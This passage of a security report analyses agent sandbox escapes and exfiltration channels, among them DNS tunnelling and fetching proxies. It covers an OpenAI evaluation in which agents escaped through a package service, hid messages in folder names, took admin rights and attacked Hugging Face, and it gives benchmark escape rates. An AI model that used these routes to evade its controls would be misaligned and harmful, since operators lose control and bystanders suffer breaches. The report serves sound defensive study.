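| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
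| Filter on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |

The allowlist was almost certain to succeed, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include. The result confirms that a network rule still works when the model obeys the attacker every time, but the experiment did not test leaks through permitted sites. The filter on suspicious addresses also had an easy test, because it refused any address with "collect" in its path, and the attack used such an address.

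Two other filters, which checked outgoing requests for secrets, also let nothing through, but those results are hard to interpret. With one of them, the agent made no attempts to send secrets. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such requests while the filter was active. However, a filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't affect what the model writes.

The 88% figure is a poor estimate of the risk with current agents because the model tested is small, most runs included no security instructions in the prompt, and the secret was in plain view. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. Later evidence is mixed. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time in Trajectory Labs' tests, but Fu and colleagues used error messages to extract a fake key from Codex and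 Claude Code in more than half of trials.

Two of the findings should also apply to larger models, because they depend on how the system is built. An agent's final answer can omit what its tools sent, and a network rule applies whatever the model decides.

### Name lookups that stayed open

Lan and colleagues did not test DNS, which many restricted networks leave open. When a program looks up a name, it sends a query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it normally gets one from the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can run that server. The program can then send data out in the name it looks up and receive a command in the answer, without ever connecting to the attacker's machine.

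This channel can carry far more data than the choice of packages. If each name carries 100 bytes and the program looks up ten names a second, it can send 8,000 bits per second. A 64-character key fits into one lookup, and sending the 10-gigabyte database would take about 116 days.

In March 2026, researchers at Phantom Labs demonstrated such a channel in Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs code for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the service's Sandbox Mode restricted outbound connections but still resolved external domain names.

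The researchers gave an agent a data file containing instructions. These instructions influenced the Python code the agent wrote to analyse the file, and that code fetched commands from an outside server through DNS lookups and ran them. The researchers could list the customer's cloud storage and extract whole files, including credentials, while the environment still reported that network access was disabled. A rule that looks for a shell attached to a network connection would probably have missed this, as with the live service that Fu and colleagues tested.

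The damage also depended on what the code was allowed to read. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could let it read every secret in the customer's secrets manager and all of the account's storage. With a narrower role, the channel would have stayed open, but much less data could have leaked through it.

AWS replied that the behaviour was intended and, instead of issuing a patch, changed its documentation to say that Sandbox Mode provides limited external network access and allows DNS resolution. The reply is defensible as a description of the product, but customers who relied on the mode's name, or on the environment's report that the network was off, would have underestimated their exposure.

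Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, concluded more broadly that perimeter controls are insufficient for agents that run code. The finding doesn't establish this, because AWS deliberately left an opening in the perimeter. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo recommended moving critical workloads to the service's VPC mode, which runs the code in the customer's own private network. That helps only if the customer also stops the network's resolver from forwarding queries for unlisted domains.

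### The package service at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the gap in the network restrictions was a service that the agents needed for their work. In July 2026, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work in order to measure the models' full ability.

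According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents' sandboxes had a shell, Python and tools for installing packages, but no direct internet access. The agents got their packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies, so it had the internet connection that the sandboxes lacked. OpenAI could also give a workload access to web content through a central cache.

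Artifactory first became a channel between sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began answering them. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. In July, after OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents began writing messages in folder names. This fits Lampson's idea of a covert channel, because folder names are meant for organising packages.

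Agents also reached the internet through Artifactory, using a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets someone make a server send a request to an address they choose. An agent in a sandbox with no route to the internet could therefore have Artifactory contact outside sites for it. Agents first succeeded at this on 26 May. A month later, they used a flaw in how Artifactory checked login tokens to gain administrator rights.

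On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline. It blocked the vulnerable paths, removed the shared login from new workloads and restricted the types of request that agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent again reached an outside website through Artifactory. OpenAI attributes this escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

The restrictions on direct network access worked at least once. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

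Once outside, the agents found a public dataset that exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took data out of OpenAI's network, including an Artifactory key for signing login tokens.

Much of the traffic at Hugging Face also went through a permitted service. The agents controlled the compromised workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A script on each worker checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded their results to it. In another case, an agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. An allowlist that included Hugging Face's site would have permitted all these transfers.

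Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

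### Signals and responses

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system without naming its operator. Three days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual calls from accounts associated with Artifactory. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The two companies then realized that they were investigating the same attack.

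OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it, which led to the discovery that they had administrator access.

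Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The June alert is the clearest example of failing to act, because the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but the evaluation continued.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but the independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They already knew how to generate the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The investigators' explanation is more specific and draws on the agents' recorded reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, so it's probably closer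 to the truth for the agents on the message board. Under either explanation, the agents wanted information from outside the sandbox, and they could get it through Artifactory.

Accounts of how quickly the agents escaped also differ. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) reports that an agent escaped within an hour, using two flaws in the package service. OpenAI's later report describes a much longer history. One of the two flaws, in the token check, was part of the June compromise, and OpenAI had blocked it before the July escape. The model that did most of the damage had also been trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. A defender who relies on the one-hour figure may underestimate how much earlier activity there was to detect.

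The reported damage grew over time. Hugging Face's first disclosure, made while the company was still assessing the effects, mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's report adds the code repositories, administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

None of the three accounts is complete. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the Wijk report. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from the logs it could recover. The public record depends almost entirely on OpenAI for the events of May and June and for how OpenAI responded to its alerts.

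Other networks were never closed. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI case with cyber evaluations at Anthropic and Google in which agents reached real organisations. The instructions for Anthropic's models described an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration in another company's test environment gave them live internet access. Google's Gemini also had an unintended internet connection. These agents didn't have to defeat a network control, so a better allowlist would have helped only if someone had checked that it was in force. An operator can check this before each run by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, and should test name lookups as well as web requests.

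### Permitted hosts that fetch other addresses

Web caches, translation sites and screenshot tools fetch URLs that users supply. If one of them is on the allowlist, an agent may be able to reach a forbidden host through it without exploiting a flaw. The proxy handles a connection to the permitted host, which then contacts the forbidden one.

This happened in another OpenAI evaluation. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents that were supposed to answer research questions wrote thousands of pages to a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, reconstructed the episode from the wiki's records and found that the permitted hosts were general-purpose fetching services. Checking only the first destination therefore didn't control where requests ended up. Lütje did not have the evaluation's configuration or internal logs, so the exact network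 policy remains uncertain.

Lütje says the episode refutes Lan and colleagues' advice to combine domain allowlists with checks on redirects. That's fair for hosts that fetch other addresses for their users. A redirect sends the agent's own software to another address, which the proxy can also check, but a fetching service makes the second request from its own machine, so the operator's proxy never handles it. The advice still holds for hosts that don't relay requests. The operator has to ask what else each host on the list can contact on a user's behalf.

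### What the countermeasures close

**Private mirrors.** A private mirror is a package server that holds copies of approved packages. An operator can fill it in advance and then disconnect it from the internet, so that no outsider sees which packages an agent requests. This removes the 10-bit-per-second channel described earlier. Artifactory did not provide this protection at OpenAI because it fetched material from outside when agents requested it.

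A disconnected mirror can still carry messages between sandboxes that share it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents could see in Artifactory's cache what other agents had fetched, even before anyone left a deliberate message. An agent with private data could therefore signal to another by choosing what to download. Giving each job its own read-only copy of the mirror prevents this. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the affected research environment.

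**Request-level rules.** GitLab recommends blocking the parts of a package service that a client never needs, such as its administration pages and the function that renews login tokens. A rule that allowed clients only to read package files would have blocked the token attack in June and the first folder-name message in July, which used a request that creates a folder.

Such rules protect only against misuse that differs from ordinary use. OpenAI had blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the agents' requests by 6 July, but the agents found another way through within two days. If a flaw lies in the function that delivers packages, the operator can't block that function without also stopping legitimate downloads. The rules are also harder to rely on than before, because a capable agent may search for flaws that neither the operator nor the vendor knows about.

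The most important correction for the OpenAI case is to restrict the package service as well, because the sandbox can call it. This follows Lampson's second rule. GitLab advises limiting the service's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. An agent that takes over the service can then reach only those registries, unless it can lift the limit from inside the service.

Data could still leave through those registries. OpenAI's agents stored stolen credentials and other files in an account on an outside artifact-storage platform and had Artifactory fetch hostile packages from it. An operator who allows access to a platform where anyone can publish has to assume that an attacker may publish there. The limit also doesn't stop messages between sandboxes, because they never leave the internal network.

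OpenAI's new design combines these ideas. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached source of web content that particular workflows need. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the restriction, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from opening new routes. OpenAI describes these changes in its own report, and no one has tested them independently yet.

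**Internal resolvers.** An internal resolver closes the DNS channel if it answers queries only for listed names and refuses all others. A resolver on the company's own network that forwards unfamiliar names to the internet will deliver the data just as a public one would. A proxy can also leak data if it looks up a name before comparing it with the allowlist, because the attacker's server will have received the name by the time the proxy refuses the connection. Ghosh's proxy avoids this by checking the list first.

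Allowing every name under a domain can leave a smaller gap, so listing exact host names is safer. Some hosting companies let customers run name servers for part of a shared domain, and a rule that permits the whole domain may also permit names an attacker controls.

**Volume monitoring.** According to GitLab, a package service for automated jobs normally handles short connections, small downloads and few errors. GitLab suggests alerts for long connections, bulk uploads, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administration page. Several of these alerts would probably have been useful at OpenAI. The main message board had about 1.2 million entries in the copy that Wijk and colleagues analysed, which is very unusual activity for a service that delivers software.

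Monitoring works poorly for small secrets. Limits on each request miss a secret sent in pieces, so Lan and colleagues recommend linking requests from the same session. But even the combined traffic for one key is tiny. Filters that search for recognisable secrets also miss encrypted ones. Hugging Face needed AI models to decode most of the payloads, which the agents had encrypted and split into chunks.

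Someone also has to act on an alert. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about an agent's reasoning or actions is false. That would have changed the outcome in June, when nobody stopped the evaluation after the problem was correctly diagnosed. But 30 minutes is far too long to stop an agent from sending out a key, because that can take a single request.

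Even with all five measures in place, an agent has to hand over its work. A patch of several hundred lines can contain a 64-character key, which a reviewer may mistake for a checksum or a test value. If the developer then publishes the patch, the key leaves the company through a channel that the operator has to keep open. No network rule solves this problem, which is the same as that of Lampson's bill. The operator can protect keys by never putting them in the sandbox, but can't keep out the private code that the agent was asked to change.

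## Do isolation boundaries hold against a capable agent?

Keeping keys and private files outside a sandbox protects them only if the agent can't get out. A boundary can fail in three ways. The operator may misconfigure it, for example by giving a container control of the program that manages every container on the machine. The kernel or the software that runs containers may have a flaw that gives hostile code more privileges than the configuration allows. Or trusted software outside the sandbox may run a file that the agent wrote inside it, which lets the agent act outside without having to break the isolation itself.

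### Escaping from a flawed container

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can escape containers through misconfigurations and known flaws. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put agents in containers and asked them to read a file on the host. To keep the tests safe, they made each host a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped its container was still inside a second sandbox.

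The researchers planted a publicly documented weakness in each of the benchmark's 18 tasks. Eight tasks involve the software that creates and runs containers, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes. The researchers told the agents to escape but not which weakness to use. Agents had a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and nobody was monitoring them. Each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

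Several stronger models came out within two months, and the researchers tested them with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table gives success rates for two of the original models and two of the newer ones.

| Time a security professional would need | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: under 10 minutes | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
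| Level 2: 10 to 30 minutes | 3 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Level 3: 30 minutes to 2 hours | 7 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| Level 4: 30 minutes to 1 hour, complex | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Level 5: 1 to 2 hours, deep system knowledge | 3 | 14% | 0% | 47% | 87% |
| All tasks | 18 | 52% | 49% | 64% | 84% |
| Token limit per attempt | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million |

These figures come from the paper's full results, which differ slightly from its main text, where Opus 4.5 has no successes at level 5. The 14% may reflect a task that Opus 4.5 solved through a kernel flaw other than the one the researchers had planted.

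The easiest tasks are the most relevant to people who run agents, because they reproduce common mistakes: running a container with full privileges, giving it a writable folder from the host, or giving it access to Docker's control interface. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in every attempt at these tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, escaped every time in two of the three.

The researchers also made configuration mistakes. During development, models found four unintended routes. Two used default login credentials left on the virtual machine, and two used other flaws in the same old kernels. If a team that specialises in sandboxes leaves such openings, an ordinary software team probably will too.

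A model can have the skill to escape and still score low because it stops trying. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, about half as often as the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened it. But in their transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped working before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures, often while asking for proof of authorisation. An attacker who got it to continue might see a much higher escape rate.

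### Larger budgets and newer models

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar. At that price, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt could make 20 independent attempts for about $20 and have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Marchand and colleagues warn that the trend is an average over many different flaws, and that a failure at a small budget doesn't rule out success at a larger one.

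Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, so the public benchmark can't measure further progress. Part of its improvement over Opus 4.5 may come from a token limit 40 times as large. The larger limit can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit and never solved either level 4 task, while Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts.

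The newer models often crashed the sandbox while trying to escape, including in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 68 of the 107 failures across the four newer models. The researchers count a crash as a failure because it would end the agent's session and attract attention. This reasoning holds only if somebody investigates the crash. If the system automatically restarts the container, the agent gets another attempt, so an unexplained crash should raise an alarm.

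Every task in the benchmark contains a known weakness, so the results don't show how often an agent would escape from a patched and correctly configured container. The researchers also told the agents to escape, so UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes* describes the original results as what models can do "when prompted to do so". But Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" left a sandbox unprompted to complete a task.

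### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can run on a user's Mac inside a Linux virtual machine, with access to folders the user chooses. In July 2026, Accomplish AI reported that an agent running this way could read and write files all over the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, without triggering a permission prompt. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) describes two weaknesses that made this possible. The virtual machine's kernel had a recently disclosed flaw that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. Cowork had also mounted the Mac's entire file system in the virtual machine with write access, and relied on the kernel to let only the administrator reach it.

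Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), it did so because the attack depends on a Linux flaw that the Linux patch repairs. Later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which keeps the agent away from the Mac's disk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that people who choose local sessions remain exposed unless they harden the configuration, for example by restricting which files the virtual machine shares.

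Oren Yomtov, the principal researcher, replied that a patch removes only one flaw from a category in which new ones regularly appear. His argument is convincing for this design. The agent reached the Mac's files because Cowork had made them available inside the virtual machine, so it did so without breaking the hypervisor, the software that separates a virtual machine from its host. If Cowork had shared only the folders the user chose, the same kernel flaw would have given the agent control of the virtual machine but no access to the rest of the disk. The Linux patch blocks this attack, but the next flaw that gives administrator rights would make it possible again.

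Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people ran local sessions, which potentially exposed them to the attack. SOCRadar, a security company, found no confirmed use of the attack outside the researchers' own test and noted that it works only in local mode with a vulnerable kernel.

Shared folders have weakened other virtual-machine sandboxes too. By default, Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, let anyone with permission to create a job expose the host's whole file system to that job. Version 3.31.0 fixes this, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210*. According to an advisory from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a similar product called Boxlite offered read-only sharing but enforced the restriction inside the virtual machine. A rule that protects the host's files, like a network rule, has to be enforced outside the agent's reach.

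A separate report on Cowork for Windows is weaker evidence about what an agent can do. The security company Armadin found that a service on the host didn't properly check requests to the virtual machine. An attacker already running code on the host could use this flaw to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the finding because the attacker needed that existing access. This is a fair objection to calling the attack an escape, since it starts outside the boundary meant to contain the agent. But losing the network restrictions would still matter to a company that relies on them to keep data in.

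### Files that other programs run

The security company Pillar found ways past the sandboxes of four coding products: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists seven findings. In most of them, the agent wrote a file it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox then acted on that file.

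| Product | Weakness | Effect | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent could change a project's Python environment | An extension outside the sandbox ran the changed program | Fixed |
| Cursor | Path rules failed to recognise some Git settings | The editor's Git extension ran a command | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project folder contained hooks, commands that run automatically at certain events | Commands ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
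| Antigravity | The agent could write the editor's task settings | The editor later ran the task | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox profile allowed whatever it didn't forbid | Code ran outside the sandbox | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control interface | Docker did work that the sandbox denied the agent | Listed as fixed |
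| Codex CLI | An allowlist checked a command's name but not its arguments | A supposedly read-only command had harmful side effects | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |

The last three rows are closer to misconfigurations. The Docker finding matches one of the easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, so three widely used products contained a mistake that even small models can exploit. Cohen and colleagues cite one advisory for this finding but don't say which of the three products it covers.

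Google considered its two cases hard to exploit because an attacker would first need to trick the user or plant an instruction in a repository the user trusts. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google then moved on. Google's reasoning is weak for a coding agent, because developers regularly open repositories that strangers wrote.

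A stronger boundary around the agent doesn't solve this problem if the developer's programs read the same folder. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox described earlier, shares the project folder directly with the host, so an editor on the host could probably run a harmful setting as soon as the agent wrote it. The code would run under the developer's account and could open a reverse shell that the sandbox's network rules would have blocked. A monitor limited to the sandbox would record only a file change.

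Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval when an agent changes files that can start programs, and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Ghosh's design similarly returns the agent's work as a patch and holds back changes to build files. Both approaches depend on a complete list of the files that can start programs, and three of the Cursor findings each involved a different kind of file. The alternative is to record which files the agent wrote and check whenever a program outside the sandbox executes one. Pillar sells a product that does this, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also doesn't report how often a planted instruction would lead an agent through the whole sequence.

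### Poor construction or better attackers

Some people blame such cases on badly built sandboxes. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* argues that OpenAI's July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. It is an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments. Much of the evidence supports this view. Tighter settings or a patch would have removed every weakness in SandboxEscapeBench, Cowork didn't need to share the whole disk, and OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to a package service with internet access.

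The article is less reliable on how the agents got out. They got through a proxy, OpenAI's package service, which ran outside the sandbox, but the article describes it as running inside. The article also recommends enforcing network rules at a lower level, though such rules were already in place.

Others argue that past tests are a poor guide because agents can now find flaws that nobody knew about, as Anthropic notes OpenAI's models did in July. A sandbox with such a flaw may pass every earlier test. Similarly, Yomtov thinks a given system is probably always exposed to some known privilege flaw, either because nobody has fixed it yet or because the fix hasn't reached that system.

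SandboxEscapeBench provides little evidence about unknown flaws, since its tasks exclude them by design. It does show how quickly a test result can go out of date. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In those four and a half months, the best success rate on the level 5 tasks rose from 14% to 87%, although the token limits differed.

The disagreement depends largely on whether an operator can know beforehand that a sandbox is built correctly. After an escape, investigators can nearly always name a setting that would have prevented it. If missing such a setting is enough to call the sandbox badly built, no escape could count against the claim that a correctly built one would hold. A fair test of that claim would require specifying the configuration before capable agents attack it.

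The two positions lead to compatible advice for operators. Most of the documented escapes used avoidable openings, so operators should close those first. Independent layers protect against the remaining flaws, because an agent that breaks one layer still has to break the next. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum and recommends further container isolation inside the virtual machine. The layers must be independent, however. In Cowork, a single kernel flaw was enough because the host's disk was already inside the virtual machine.

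### Scoring a sandbox

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a scale that could make the argument about construction more precise. It divides a sandbox into seven layers (separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of harmful actions, and logging) and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4.

| Score | What enforces the restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
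| 0 | Nothing | Unlimited use of memory |
| 1 | The program's cooperation | A proxy setting that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass but an operator can reconfigure | A proxy that all traffic must pass through |
| 3 | The kernel, permanently once applied | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | The absence of the resource | A sandbox without a network device |

A sandboxed product can score well for separation from the host and poorly for credentials. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for separation but 1 for credentials, because that code can read keys from environment variables. Claude Code scores 3 each for separation, files and network, but only 1 for credentials. According to TechRadar, the scale treats exfiltration as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, so neither product passes on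 its own.

Recent failures show that a good score can be misleading. The network boundary in OpenAI's incident failed even though TechRadar rates it at about 2, which meets the threshold for exfiltration. A kernel restriction scores 3 because a program can't undo it, but a program that exploits a kernel flaw might. Cowork's local virtual machine would presumably have scored 4 for separation from the host. Its score for files would have depended on whether the scorer knew about the hidden connection to the disk. None of the seven layers directly covers trusted programs that run what the agent writes.

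The method for combining products is also optimistic. It takes the higher score at each layer, which is correct only if every relevant action must pass through the stronger control. If one product's proxy handles web requests but the other product leaves name lookups open, data can leave through those lookups.

TechRadar could not score most of OpenAI's environment because the public disclosures didn't describe the file boundary or the resource limits. With full disclosure, the scale could show whether a sandbox lacked a standard control, and so whether an escape was due to poor construction, but not whether a high-scoring sandbox will contain an agent. To test that, researchers would need to score many sandboxes, attack them all, and check whether the higher-scoring ones failed less often. georgebuilds marks the taxonomy as awaiting community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all of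 its product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests.

### What has been tested

Two companies tested their own isolation systems and reported no escapes. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* says every SandboxEscapeBench scenario was run against Edera Zones, the company's isolation product, with no escapes from a properly configured deployment. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a product that lacks SandboxEscapeBench's 18 planted weaknesses should stop attacks that rely on them. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* says none of the company's offensive agents has escaped its sandboxes, which have seven layers of controls.

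Virtual machine isolation has also failed. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how security researchers used Claude in work that produced an escape from QEMU and UTM, which run virtual machines on desktop computers. People directed that work, so it doesn't show that an agent could escape alone.

| Configuration | Published result | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Containers with known weaknesses | Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in all 18 tasks | Marchand and colleagues |
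| Coding agents' own sandboxes | Four products failed; vendors have fixed most of the findings | Cohen and colleagues |
| Claude Cowork's local virtual machine on a Mac | Failed | Accomplish AI |
| QEMU and UTM | Failed against researchers using Claude | Calif |
| Edera Zones | No escapes in the 18 scenarios | Edera, the vendor |
| CrowdStrike's layered sandbox | No escapes by its own agents | CrowdStrike, the vendor |
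| Patched and correctly configured containers | Outside the scope of SandboxEscapeBench | None in these studies |
| gVisor and Firecracker | Outside the scope of SandboxEscapeBench | None in these studies |

SandboxEscapeBench doesn't show whether virtual machines hold against a capable agent. It ran its containers inside virtual machines and reports no escapes from them, but the agents' target file was inside the virtual machine, so an agent that reached it had no reason to go further. The developers of Sandlock and of Ghosh's microVM system checked their own systems, but not by having a capable agent try to break them.

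Security agencies and researchers most often recommend a patched microVM or a container inside a virtual machine, but these configurations have the least published evidence from independent attacks by current models. An operator can run SandboxEscapeBench against a planned configuration to find known mistakes. A pass would apply only to the benchmark's 18 weaknesses and to the model and token budget used, so the operator would need to repeat the test when either the model or the budget changes.

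## How much useful work do the restrictions cost?

An agent in a sandbox with no network and no secrets can't open a reverse shell and has little data worth exfiltrating. It also can't download a package, look up documentation or test its code against a live service. Supporters of these restrictions believe that most coding work can be done without these abilities or with controlled access to them. Critics expect developers to switch the restrictions off.

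Critics have some evidence that the restrictions hinder useful work. Anthropic describes the sandbox built into Claude Code as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

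The delay that sandboxes and monitors add, such as AgentBouncer's 47 seconds per task, is usually tolerable. A more serious problem is that the restrictions prevent the agent from finishing some tasks.

### Twelve agents under three policies

*Permission Denied* measures this cost directly. It comes from Accomplish AI, the company that reported the Cowork flaw. The researchers tested 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling software, setting up servers and analysing data. Each agent was a model paired with a harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

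- The open policy gives the agent administrator rights, a writable file system and an unrestricted network.
- The ordinary-account policy removes only the administrator rights.
- The strict policy, based on security controls from the US standards institute NIST, also limits web access to 205 domains, makes most files outside the working folders read-only and blocks further routes to administrator rights.

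Before each run, probes checked that the sandbox refused every forbidden operation, withstood simple attempts to get around it and still allowed permitted operations. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the run and started again in a new sandbox. They didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents saw only ordinary system errors.

| Model | Success, open | Success, ordinary account | Success, strict | Change in cost, open to strict |
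|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
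| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| Average | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | |

Every agent succeeded less often and cost more under the strict policy than under the open one. Removing administrator rights lowered the average success rate by about 12 points, and the allowlist and other strict rules together lowered it by only 2 more. An allowlist alone might have a different effect, because some tasks fail under either kind of restriction. The researchers never tested one on an agent that kept its administrator rights.

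The researchers also checked which tasks were still possible under the strict policy. The benchmark's own solutions worked unchanged for 50 tasks. For another 32, the researchers had to write new solutions that obeyed the policy. Of those 32 original solutions, 6 failed because of the network rules alone, 15 because of the rules on files and privileges, and 11 because of a combination of the two. The remaining seven tasks were impossible. Six required the agent to write to protected system folders, and one failed because of the network rules alone.

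Without the impossible tasks, and with five overly narrow automatic graders corrected, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. About half of the original 14-point loss therefore came from tasks that the policy ruled out or work that the graders wrongly marked as failed. Most of the rest came from the 32 tasks that needed new solutions, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose to 2.6 times what it had been. On the other 50 tasks, success fell by 2 points, which could be chance.

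### What agents did when refused

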